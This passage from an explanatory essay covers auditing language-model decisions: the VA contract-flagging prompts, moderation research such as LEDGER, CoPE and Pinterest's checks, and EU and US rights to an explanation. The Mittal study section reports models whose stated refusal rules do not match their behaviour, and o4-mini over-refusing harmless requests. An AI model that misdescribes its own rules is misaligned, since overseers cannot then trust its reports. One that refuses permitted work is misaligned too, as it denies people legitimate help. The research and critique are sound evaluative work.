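Another DOGE employee, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia, built a similar tool in 2025 for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former soldiers. Trump had ordered a review of the department's contracts within 30 days. Lavingia's program had a language model mark contracts that did not directly support patient care as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and showed them to experts in AI and government purchasing.

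Lavingia's instructions were much longer than Fox's but still left important terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" and DEI. Lavingia also told the model to consider whether a price was reasonable without giving it typical prices. The model marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because it was several steps removed from clinical care. ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Such revisions push the model to flag more contracts, regardless of which kind of mistake is more common.

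The program showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. One contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model filled in every field as "not found" and still labeled the contract "munchable", on the assumption that the work was administrative. The prompt should have offered a third answer for cases with too little information.

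Few VA contracts were flagged for DEI, although that prompt didn't define the term either. Purchasing experts told ProPublica that information about DEI would rarely appear in a contract's opening pages, but the humanities descriptions were full of references to people, cultures and audiences. When a prompt leaves a term undefined, which documents the model flags therefore depends heavily on which part of each document it is given.

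Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He said he had to use an older model already under contract and knew others would vet his list before anyone made a final decision. The model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands of dollars, and Lavingia said VA staff later corrected errors in contract values. The department defended its use of AI to examine contracts as "a commonsense precedent".

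Vetting is a serious safeguard if the reviewers can read the whole contract, know what the service is for and can reject the label. McDonald saw one-sentence rationales of unknown origin, and DOGE overruled him when he objected.

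## Comparing model decisions with written and self-stated policies

The prompts used to sort the humanities grants and the veterans' contracts left key terms undefined. Many operators instead put a full written policy in the prompt. Even a long policy leaves some cases open, and the model's answers in those cases depend on what it learned in training.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) describes how policy prompts are changing content moderation. When a platform trained a classifier on human labels, a few labellers could misread the guidelines without much harm, because the other labels mostly outweighed their mistakes. With a policy prompt, the platform can change its rules by editing a document, but its moderation decisions depend on how a single model interprets that document. Even replacing paragraphs with bullet points can change a model's answers. Palla and colleagues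 point out that it is hard to verify whether a prompt conveys what the policy's writers meant. In practice, someone has to compare the model's decisions with those of people who know the policy.

### Cases that a policy leaves open

In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) made this comparison for a policy that sorts social media posts into three categories. Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. Offensive speech contains profanity or insults but does not target a protected characteristic. All other posts are classed as normal. The policy does not mention jokes among friends or slurs that a group has adopted for itself.

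They gave this policy to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with 500 posts from HateXplain, a public dataset. According to the dataset's labels, 137 of the posts mentioned a protected group without being hate speech. The model labelled 56 of them (41%) as hate speech.

### How LEDGER adds rules

Badhe and Tiwari's method, LEDGER, leaves both the policy and the model unchanged and adds a short list of rules to the prompt. A larger model writes the rules based on the smaller model's mistakes on 240 to 480 labelled items. The final lists have 10 or 11 rules.

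The model is instructed to check the most serious category first and, within each category, exceptions before violations. One exception classifies a post as normal if it uses a reclaimed slur among friends or condemns bigotry. Every rule also includes conditions under which it does not apply. This exception, for example, does not cover posts that express hostility towards the group. If no rule fits, the model falls back on the policy. It writes a one-sentence reason and the numbers of the rules it used, then its decision.

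LEDGER uses these citations to record how each rule performs. For example, the model cited a rule that treats profanity as normal when it only adds emphasis for 47 of the 480 training posts. The rule turned a wrong answer into a right one in 19 of them and did the opposite in 3. Another 23 answers were right both with and without the rules, and 2 were wrong both times. LEDGER locks a rule if at least 80% of the answers that cite it are right, at least 80% of the changes are improvements, and it adds no false positives for protected groups. It deletes rules that the model never cites or that do net harm, and sends the rest back for revision. Of the ten HateXplain rules, only the profanity rule qualified for locking.

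### Errors fixed and correct decisions broken

A new rule can correct some decisions and spoil others, so the change in accuracy is

(errors fixed − correct decisions broken) / number of items.

If a change corrects 60 errors across 1,000 items but makes 25 correct decisions wrong, accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points (35 / 1,000). Those 25 new errors are negative flips, which a model update can also cause.

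Badhe and Tiwari also tried a plain list of rules, which the larger model wrote from the mistakes alone. The list did not put exceptions first or limit its rules, and it was written without being checked against decisions that were already right. On HateXplain, it fixed 89 errors but made 96 correct decisions wrong, so accuracy fell by 1.4 points. LEDGER fixed 79 errors and made 37 correct decisions wrong.

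| Test | Accuracy, policy alone | Accuracy with LEDGER | Errors fixed | Correct decisions broken | False positives in tracked groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, 500 posts | 60.2% | 68.6% | 79 | 37 | 40.9% → 16.8% |
| Social Bias Frames, 350 posts | 73.1% | 80.0% | 49 | 25 | 7.4% → 18.5% |
| Unfair-ToS, 350 contract clauses | 75.1% | 85.7% | 46 | 9 | 19.1% → 9.8% |

In the last column, the groups for the two sets of posts are demographic, and a false positive is a post wrongly labelled as hate speech. The groups for the contracts are topics such as liability and termination, so the contracts row is not evidence about fairness to protected groups.

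On HateXplain, LEDGER cut these false positives from 56 to 23. It eliminated them for posts mentioning women, gay people or refugees, but for posts mentioning Jewish people they fell only from 9 of 11 to 7 of 11.

On Social Bias Frames, false positives rose from 2 of 27 posts to 5 of 27, which the paper's abstract does not mention. An increase of three posts could be chance, but all six rule lists that Badhe and Tiwari tried on this dataset raised the rate, one of them to 12 of 27. The likely reason is that the model had mostly missed veiled insults when given the policy alone, so the new rules made it look for them, and it then also flagged posts that contained none. LEDGER's settings penalized a list only if the rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. With that allowance set to zero, the rate still rose to 4 of 27.

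False positives can also fall when more hate speech goes undetected. The plain list had a false positive rate of only 7.3% on HateXplain, well below LEDGER's, but its score for detecting hate speech collapsed, probably because it no longer classified many posts as hate speech.

LEDGER's elaborate structure may add little accuracy. A rival method that rewrote the whole list in each round and also looked at decisions that were already correct got one fewer of the 500 HateXplain posts right. LEDGER's advantages over it were fewer false positives for protected groups (16.8% against 27.7%) and a separate record for each rule.

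### Learned rules can change the policy

A rule that brings decisions closer to the labels may still depart from the policy. The HateXplain policy treats demeaning people for a protected characteristic as hate speech. One learned rule moves stereotyping of demographic or migrant groups into the milder "offensive" category, unless the post contains severe racial slurs, incites violence or calls the group subhuman. The rule seems to narrow the policy. In training, it removed 14 false positives for protected groups, more than any other rule, but the model was right on only 30 of the 63 posts for which it cited the rule. On Social Bias Frames, the learned rules widened the policy by extending hate speech to mockery of people's weight and of feminist advocacy, neither of which the policy lists.

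The rules follow the judgments of the people who labelled the datasets, and those judgments may differ from the policy. When labels and policy conflict, someone with authority over the policy has to decide which is right. Badhe and Tiwari recommend that experts and affected groups review the rules before use. Ten rules are few enough to read, which is an advantage over a classifier trained on thousands of labels.

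The rules can also carry over to other models. Badhe and Tiwari gave the HateXplain list to GLM-5.2, which had played no part in writing or testing it. With the list, GLM-5.2 wrongly labelled 26% of the 137 posts as hate speech, down from 55%.

### Did the cited rule cause the decision?

With LEDGER's rules in the prompt, the models cited at least one rule in 88% to 100% of test decisions. These citations give users something specific to dispute if they appeal. But a citation is a kind of self-explanation, and Badhe and Tiwari acknowledge that it does not prove the rule caused the decision. The models are also instructed to check the exceptions first, but a language model can ignore that order, while a conventional program would have to follow it.

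There is some evidence that the citations affect the decisions. The model writes the rule number before the decision, so the number can influence the decision. Badhe and Tiwari also report that editing or removing a rule mainly changed decisions that had cited it, though they give no figures.

An operator could test whether a cited rule affected the decision by deleting that rule, running the item several times, and then doing the same with a rule the model did not cite. If the decision changes only when the cited rule is missing, the citation is probably faithful. If the decision stays the same without the cited rule, the result is weak evidence either way, because another rule or the policy itself may be enough to produce the same answer.

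### Past decisions as guidance

Some systems also show the model how the operator decided similar cases, and those records may contain mistakes. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how such records affect decisions on 65 refund, warranty and claim requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed the model each request with three near-copies and a recorded outcome for each copy. Changing those outcomes from "deny" to "approve", with the same facts and policy, raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points. When a keyword search chose the cases from a store, reversing every stored outcome moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not detectably follow the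 recorded outcomes, but even cases without outcomes affected them. All six Claude and GPT models approved a request 13 to 41 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak by comparison. The researchers chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, so the effects on routine requests are probably smaller.

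### Choosing a threshold with a gold set

An operator whose model returns scores can use a gold set to estimate the errors each threshold would produce. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts break a policy, and the operator has made this estimate for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Violations missed (false negatives) | Harmless posts flagged (false positives) | All posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
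|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 198 | 288 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 70% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids wrongly flagging 168 harmless posts but misses 20 more violations. The lower threshold is better only if one missed violation does more harm than 8.4 wrongly flagged posts. That may be true for threats of violence but is unlikely to be true for swearing. The gold set doesn't measure the relative harm of these errors, so someone responsible for the policy has to choose the ratio.

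The last column also depends on how common violations are. In a gold set with 100 violations and 100 harmless posts, the 0.5 threshold would flag 90 violations and about 2 harmless posts, so 98% of its flags would be right, compared with 31% in the real mix. Badhe and Tiwari's contract test also overrepresents unfair clauses, which make up 171 of its 350 clauses (49%) but only about 11% of the full test collection.

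### Keeping watch at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest checks a language model's labels against human judgment. Every day, Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. The model labels a sample of content using a policy prompt of roughly 3,000 tokens. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, not to remove content.

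Before a new measurement starts, policy experts label a gold set. The team compares the model with the majority vote of three human reviewers, on both the resulting estimates and the quality of the decisions. It launches the measurement only if the differences are within that policy's tolerance bounds. Dobi and colleagues do not publish the bounds, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

After the launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the model on updated gold sets. Any change to the policy, prompt or model needs expert review and must meet the gold-set standard again. If the measured share suddenly rises, the team first relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts, in case the model has changed rather than the content.

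Their comparison of several models on one policy's gold set shows why a model update needs a new test. Claude Opus 4.6's recall, the share of violations it caught, was 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. Gemini also flagged more harmless content. Switching between the two models would change many labels even if the policy stayed the same. An operator that uses a score threshold might need a new one after such a switch, much as Priest reset Jev's threshold to match the GPT models' payout rates. Pinterest instead adjusts the prompt's wording to minimize false positives while still catching enough violations.

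A single human reviewer is also an imperfect standard. On the same gold set, the majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 points higher than one reviewer on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct.

False positives are the main problem when violations are rare. If θ is the true share of violating views, r the share of violations that the model catches and f the share of harmless content that it flags, then

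measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose that 1 view in 1,000 goes to violating content, and that the model catches 90% of violations (r = 0.9) and flags 0.1% of harmless content (f = 0.001). The measured share is then about 0.0009 + 0.0010 = 0.0019, almost twice the true share. An operator who knows both error rates can recover the true share as (measured share − f) / (r − f). Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and corrects it when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

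Such a low false positive rate is hard to estimate. A gold set with 1,000 harmless items would contain about one false positive, and a model that made no mistakes on it could still have a true rate of 0.3%. Dobi and colleagues draw the items for human checking from the same random sample as the other items, because a convenient set of examples could misstate the error rate on widely viewed content. To find enough violations, they sample content more heavily if another model rates it as risky, which makes violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. They then weight the results to correct for this oversampling.

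A model can flag the right number of posts and still make many wrong decisions. At the 0.8 threshold in the table, the model flags 100 posts, as many as break the policy, but it misclassifies 60 posts. That would be acceptable for Pinterest's purpose, since it only wants the total. But a bank that tested its refund model only by comparing totals could approve the right number of refunds while paying some customers who don't qualify and refusing others who do.

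### CoPE, a model trained on contradictory policies

A general-purpose model has learned common ideas about hate speech, which can lead it to misapply a policy that defines the term unusually. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rely on the policy text instead. CoPE has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card. It takes a policy and a piece of text and outputs 0 or 1.

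For each of seven topics, such as hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones. For some topics, they also wrote versions with small changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. In training, the same post appeared with different policies and different correct answers. For example, a post mocking a religion might break a strict policy but be allowed under one that prohibits only threats. A model that had learned only what hate speech usually looks like would get many of these cases wrong.

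This training works only if each policy is unambiguous. To find ambiguities, the team had Claude 3 Opus paraphrase each policy. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 then labelled the same posts under both versions. People examined the posts whose labels differed and clarified the policy, repeating the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

Any operator can try this on its own policy before building a gold set. If a bank's model pays different customers when the policy's wording changes from "substantial loss" to "considerable loss", the policy probably needs a dollar figure. But matching labels do not prove that the model applies the policy correctly. The same tool labeled posts under both versions, so it could make the same mistake under both, and people reviewed only the posts where its labels differed.

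On posts and policies kept out of its training, CoPE reached an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. Its weakest topic was harassment, at 73%, but GPT-4o scored 30% there because it caught only 17% of violations. CoPE had an advantage in these comparisons because the test policies were variations on its training policies and the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. On an outside hate-speech dataset, the two models tied at 84%. GPT-4o is also an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how CoPE compares with current models.

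The published tables give one set of scores per topic and dataset, so they don't show how often CoPE changes its answer when only the policy changes. A direct test would remove one group from the list of protected groups and check that labels change only for posts attacking that group. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English and did not check whether it treats demographic groups equally. CoPE also gives no reasons for its answers. But anyone can download the model, so an auditor can read the scores behind each answer and keep the exact version for later tests.

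### Asking a model for its own rules

Chatbots also refuse some requests when the prompt contains no policy. Developers train them to do this, but the training doesn't produce a rulebook that anyone can look up. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) therefore asked four models to state their rules and compared those rules with what the models did.

Mittal used 45 categories of potentially harmful requests, including sexual violence, copyright infringement and risky financial advice. For each one, the model answered five questions about its default response, when it refuses, when it complies, whether framing a request as fiction or professional work makes a difference, and how it would sum up its policy in one sentence. DeepSeek-V3.1 then sorted the stated rules into four types:

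- **Absolute:** the model claims to refuse every request in the category.
- **Conditional:** it names exceptions, such as educational use.
- **Adaptive:** it names exceptions and says that framing also matters.
- **Opaque:** it states no clear rule.

Mittal calls DeepSeek an external judge, although it was one of the four models tested. GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed with 43 of the 45 classifications DeepSeek made of its own rules, so there is no sign that DeepSeek favoured itself.

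Mittal sent the models test requests in new conversations that did not mention the rules. The main set contained 450 harmful requests and 9,000 altered versions, with changes such as slang, misspellings or another language. A category's consistency score is the share of its scored requests to which the model responded as its rule predicted. The overall score is the average across categories, excluding the opaque ones.

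| Model | Overall consistency | Consistency on absolute rules | Absolute rules | Opaque rules | Refusals, original → altered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 0.777 | 20 | 13 | 94% → 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0.324 | 9 | 0 | 67% → 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 0.264 | 34 | 0 | 66% → 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 0.214 | 36 | 0 | 56% → 19% |

DeepSeek claimed that it always refuses requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. All four models claimed that they always refuse requests about poisoning animals, but their consistency in that category ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

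A model is not tested on categories for which it doesn't state a clear rule. When asked for its policy on hate speech, o4-mini replied only that it couldn't share that. Mittal also reports a score that multiplies consistency by the share of categories with a clear rule. This adjustment lowers o4-mini's score from 0.800 to 0.568, barely above GPT-4.1's. GPT-4o would have classified another 13 of o4-mini's rules as opaque. If consistency on the remaining 19 stayed at 0.800, the adjusted score would be about 0.34, well below GPT-4.1's.

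o4-mini scored 0.800 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.566 in the 32 categories for which all four models stated a rule, so missing rules do not explain o4-mini's lead. Multiplying a model's score by the share of categories for which it stated a rule would count a missing rule as a violated one, so it is better to report the two figures separately.

A more serious problem is that the score hardly depends on which rule the model stated. All three types of clear rule predict a refusal for every request in the main set, because Mittal assumes that none of these requests meets a stated exception. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this set, even if it had described broad exceptions. Two other test sets included harmless requests, but none of the 14,072 recorded mismatches came from them. o4-mini refused 100% of the requests in one of these sets, which consists of harmless requests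 that sound dangerous. Its high consistency therefore seems to come largely from refusing a lot. Some of those refusals came from Microsoft's content filter, because Mittal counted the requests it blocked as refusals by the model.

Some models also seem to have had easier tests than others. GPT-4.1's 32 adaptive rules scored an average of 0.636 and produced about 113 mismatches. That fits a test of ten requests per category, since 32 × 10 × 0.364 is about 116. The same arithmetic gives about 200 requests per category for its absolute and conditional rules. Most of the extra requests must have been altered versions, which all the models refused less often. GPT-4.1 stated far more adaptive rules than the others, so its test was probably easier. On absolute rules alone, GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 0.25 to 0.06.

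The questions presented every category as a safety matter, which may also have led the models to overstate their rules. A model asked for its safety policy on religious proselytising, for example, may answer as if the subject were dangerous. Some requests also fit their category poorly. One request under burglary came from someone who wanted to claim part of a neighbour's yard, and Mittal counted GPT-4.1's advice as a broken rule.

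These flaws make the exact scores and the ranking doubtful, but the gap between the models' stated policies and their behaviour is too large to dismiss. DeepSeek's stated policy was absolute refusal in 34 of the 45 categories, but it refused only 14% of the altered harmful requests. Operators should not accept a model's description of its own rules as documentation of its behaviour.

A bank could run a fairer version of this test on refunds. It would ask the model what loss counts as "substantial", then give it complaints that differ only in the size of the loss, over a wide range, and record where its answer changes. Because the losses would fall on both sides of the stated figure, a model that always said No would fail. If the model named no figure, the bank would record that and could still find the model's threshold from its answers.

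## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

An auditor can query a model thousands of times, but a person whose application is rejected usually sees only one answer. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person a right to an explanation if a company made an important decision about them solely by automated means. The leading judgment on what the explanation must contain arose from a refused phone contract for €10 a month.

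### Very good credit, and a refusal

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

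In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. The company gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK then went to court herself. Her case showed that the score the company had sent her indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not pay €10 a month, so the explanation seemed to describe a different decision from the one she wanted to contest.

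The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert said she would need the personal data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR requires.

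### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, in plain language, and enable her to understand which of her personal data the system used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the system used them. A company can't withhold an explanation on the grounds that its system is complicated.

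The Court derived this standard from the explanation's purpose. The GDPR lets people contest a fully automated decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. CK could hardly use these rights without knowing the reasons for the refusal. The test of an explanation is therefore whether it lets her understand and contest the decision.

Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation passes this test. An expert might be able to recompute CK's score from a formula with weights for twenty factors, but most customers could not tell from it why they were refused the contract. As a simpler alternative, the Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, such as "with two more years at the same address, you would have passed". The Court wrote only that the Vienna court "could" find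 such information sufficient, so companies do not have to use counterfactuals and cannot assume that one will always be enough.

The word "actually" in the ruling matters most to an auditor because it means the explanation must be faithful to the process that led to this refusal. A plausible account of how credit scoring generally works is not enough. The Court applied the same idea to CK's two conflicting results. If Dun & Bradstreet had made a separate assessment for the phone operator, CK has a right to see it, and the company must explain why it differed from the one she received.

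CK herself has weaker means of checking the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can verify it, but the Court did not adopt that condition. It pointed instead to her separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. She can confirm that the data are correct and still not know whether the company has described the calculation honestly.

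A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A judge can therefore examine the formula even if CK never does, but may need an expert to understand it.

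### From a credit score to a language model

Dun & Bradstreet's system, which was not a language model, calculated a score from a set of factors. An expert could say what a complete account of the system would contain.

Much of the Court's reasoning does not depend on this. The right covers the automated use of personal data to reach a result, whatever the technique. A lender that rejects applications with a language model would have to explain what its system did, and could not refuse because the model has billions of parameters. Blaming the model would probably fail too, as it did for the US government, under different law, in the case about humanities grants.

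It is less clear what the lender would have to tell the applicant. A language model processes every word of an application, so an accurate list of the data it used could be the whole file, which would be almost useless as an explanation. The lender could prompt the model to explain its decision, but a self-explanation describes the principles "actually applied" only if it is faithful, and the court did not have to consider how a company could show that.

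Counterfactual explanations are also harder to verify when a language model makes the decision. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that an income of $57,000 instead of $54,000 would have led to approval. With a fixed formula, anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result. With a language model, the statement may be true for one wording of the application and false for another, or the change in the decision may have come from run-to-run variation. The lender should run both the original and the altered application several times before making the claim. Asking the model for the figure is not enough, because a model's explanation of what would have changed its answer can be wrong.

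The judgment also does not deal with a system that can return different results from the same data. If a model has a 0.55 probability of approving an application and sampling produces a refusal, facts about the applicant do not fully explain the outcome. An honest explanation would mention that another run would more likely than not have led to approval. A lender may be reluctant to write this in a letter, but leaving it out would mislead the applicant about the procedure.

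The GDPR right is also limited to decisions "based solely on automated processing", which matters for many uses of language models. As Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, the Court had already read "decision" broadly for credit scores in 2023. Still, the applicant may fall outside the rule if a model only recommends a refusal and an employee seriously considers the case before deciding.

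### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which covers decisions with some human involvement. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the deployer to give the explanation. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, not the company that built it.

The duty applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. It covers every category on that list except critical infrastructure. The law firm COBALT names recruitment and creditworthiness checks among these uses. Refunds of bank charges are not on the list, so a customer whose complaint a model rejects would have to rely on other law. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their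 health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". An applicant could ask how much a model's score influenced a loan officer's final decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably matter most for decisions like this one, which a person makes with the help of a model.

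BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the reasoning in CK's case should also govern Article 86. This is plausible, since both texts call for something "meaningful" and neither right is much use if people cannot act on what they learn. BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers discover biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. Article 86's wording gives less support for this, because "the main elements of the decision" most naturally means the reasons for one person's result, not the test records of the whole system. BEUC asks for official guidelines to settle such points.

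### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX so, read on its own, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

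Probably nobody can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk has been postponed. A claimant could argue that there is no need to wait for that rule, since Annex III already lists the high-risk systems.

That reply is hard to sustain because the same regulation also amends Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III rules start to apply. The Act applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Every credit-scoring system in use today was on the market before December 2027. On this reading, a bank that uses one owes no explanation under Article 86 now, and may owe none in 2028 if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August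 2030, whether or not their design changes.

A court could read the exemption more narrowly, because the regulation's preamble justifies it as a way to spare existing products new requirements and certification, and does not mention people's right to an explanation. Still, Article 86 is most likely formally in force but with little or no practical effect before December 2027. Until then, someone like CK has to rely on the GDPR.

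The first court case on Article 86 is unlikely to resolve this. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that its automatic calculation of fees fell under the article. The first question in the official notice, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether a consumer has the right to know which elements and parameters went into such invoices. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith wrote in May 2026 that neither this case nor a second one could yet succeed under Article 86. The customer's argument also faces obstacles besides timing, because Annex III does not list phone billing and a program that adds up call charges may not be an AI system at all.

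### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law already imposes a narrower duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific, principal reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reports that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, warned lenders using AI that this checklist would often not be enough. If a model's refusal was based on a factor that is not on the form, ticking the nearest box would give the applicant a false reason.

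The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026 but appears to have left the duty to state reasons alone. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, effective from 21 July, and none of them concerns that duty. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that in May the bureau restated the duty for lenders using machine learning. However, under one of the three changes, Regulation B no longer recognises claims based on the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral criterion because it put one group at a disadvantage. An applicant who discovers such a criterion in a refusal letter can therefore do less about it.

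The US duty covers only credit, and it does not require the lender to describe the procedure or say what would have changed the result. But it applies whether or not a person took part in the decision. The words "actually considered" have much the same effect as "actually applied" in CK's case. If a model's self-explanation cites low income but the decision depended on the applicant's postcode, a lender that copies the explanation into its letter gives an inaccurate reason.

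### An explanation can be correct and still not help

A faithful explanation may still give the applicant no grounds for contesting the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether common explanation methods can provide grounds for overturning a decision. They distinguish contestability, where people argue that a decision was wrong, from recourse, where people accept the decision and ask what they could change to get a better one.

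People often judge an explanation by rules of thumb. One is the monotonicity rule, that a better value on one feature should not worsen the outcome if everything else stays the same. For example, higher savings should not make a loan less likely. The rule has exceptions, but if it holds and an explanation shows the model breaking it, the applicant would seem to have a strong case.

Freiesleben and colleagues give a counterexample with a single feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1 and could be an index of savings. The true probability that an applicant repays is equal to x, and the lender approves anyone whose probability is above 0.5. The model has learned the wrong relationship. Its score is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so the score rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0.

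LIME is the attribution method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores for similar inputs. For an applicant with x = 0.6, it examines values between 0.5 and 0.7. The model's score falls steadily there, so LIME fits it perfectly with a slope of −2, which breaches the monotonicity rule. But every score in this range is at least 0.6, so the model approves every applicant, and every approval is correct. The breach proves that the model's probabilities are wrong, but it gives no reason to overturn any decision in this range.

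Trying other values of x in the same model makes the problem clearer.

| x (true probability) | Model's score | Model's decision | Correct decision | LIME's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Refuse | Refuse | +2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Approve | Approve | −2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Refuse | Approve | −2 |

The applicants at 0.6 and 0.8 get the same explanation, but only one of the decisions is right. LIME can also miss a breach. At x = 0.5, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, so LIME gives a slope of zero, as if savings did not matter.

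The counterexample has a weakness, because the applicant at 0.6 got the loan and has nothing to contest. In this model, every refused applicant with a negative slope was refused wrongly, so for them the breach would be excellent evidence of the error. A small change to the model removes this weakness. If the model gave applicants around x = 0.2 a score of 0.4 − x, LIME would again reveal a breach, but all of these applicants would still deserve their refusals.

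Counterfactuals have a similar limit, which matters because the Court suggested them. The applicant at 0.2 could truthfully be told that a value of 0.26 would have led to approval, since the model's score there is 0.52. But the correct decision at 0.26 is also a refusal. The explanation meets the Court's demand for a clear account of how different data would have changed the result, and it tells the applicant how to get a loan, but it gives no sign that the approval at 0.26 would be a mistake.

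Freiesleben and colleagues found an odder case in real data. They trained a decision tree on 800 of the 1,000 records in a German credit dataset, and the tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. They chose this applicant because the difference was so small. They also let the tree grow without limit, which made it a poor model. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everybody would have been right in 70%. The example therefore shows that a model can make such a decision, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

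Their conclusion is a little too pessimistic for a case like this. The two decisions conflict with the rule that a larger loan should not be easier to get, so at least one must be wrong, and the explanation alone can't show which. But the applicant can ask whether the lender stands by the approval at 1,382. If it does, it has no good reason to refuse 1,344. They also deliberately leave out ethical grounds for a challenge. If a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have got the loan with a different ethnic background, the applicant has a serious complaint whether or not the prediction was accurate.

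### Evidence that could overturn a decision

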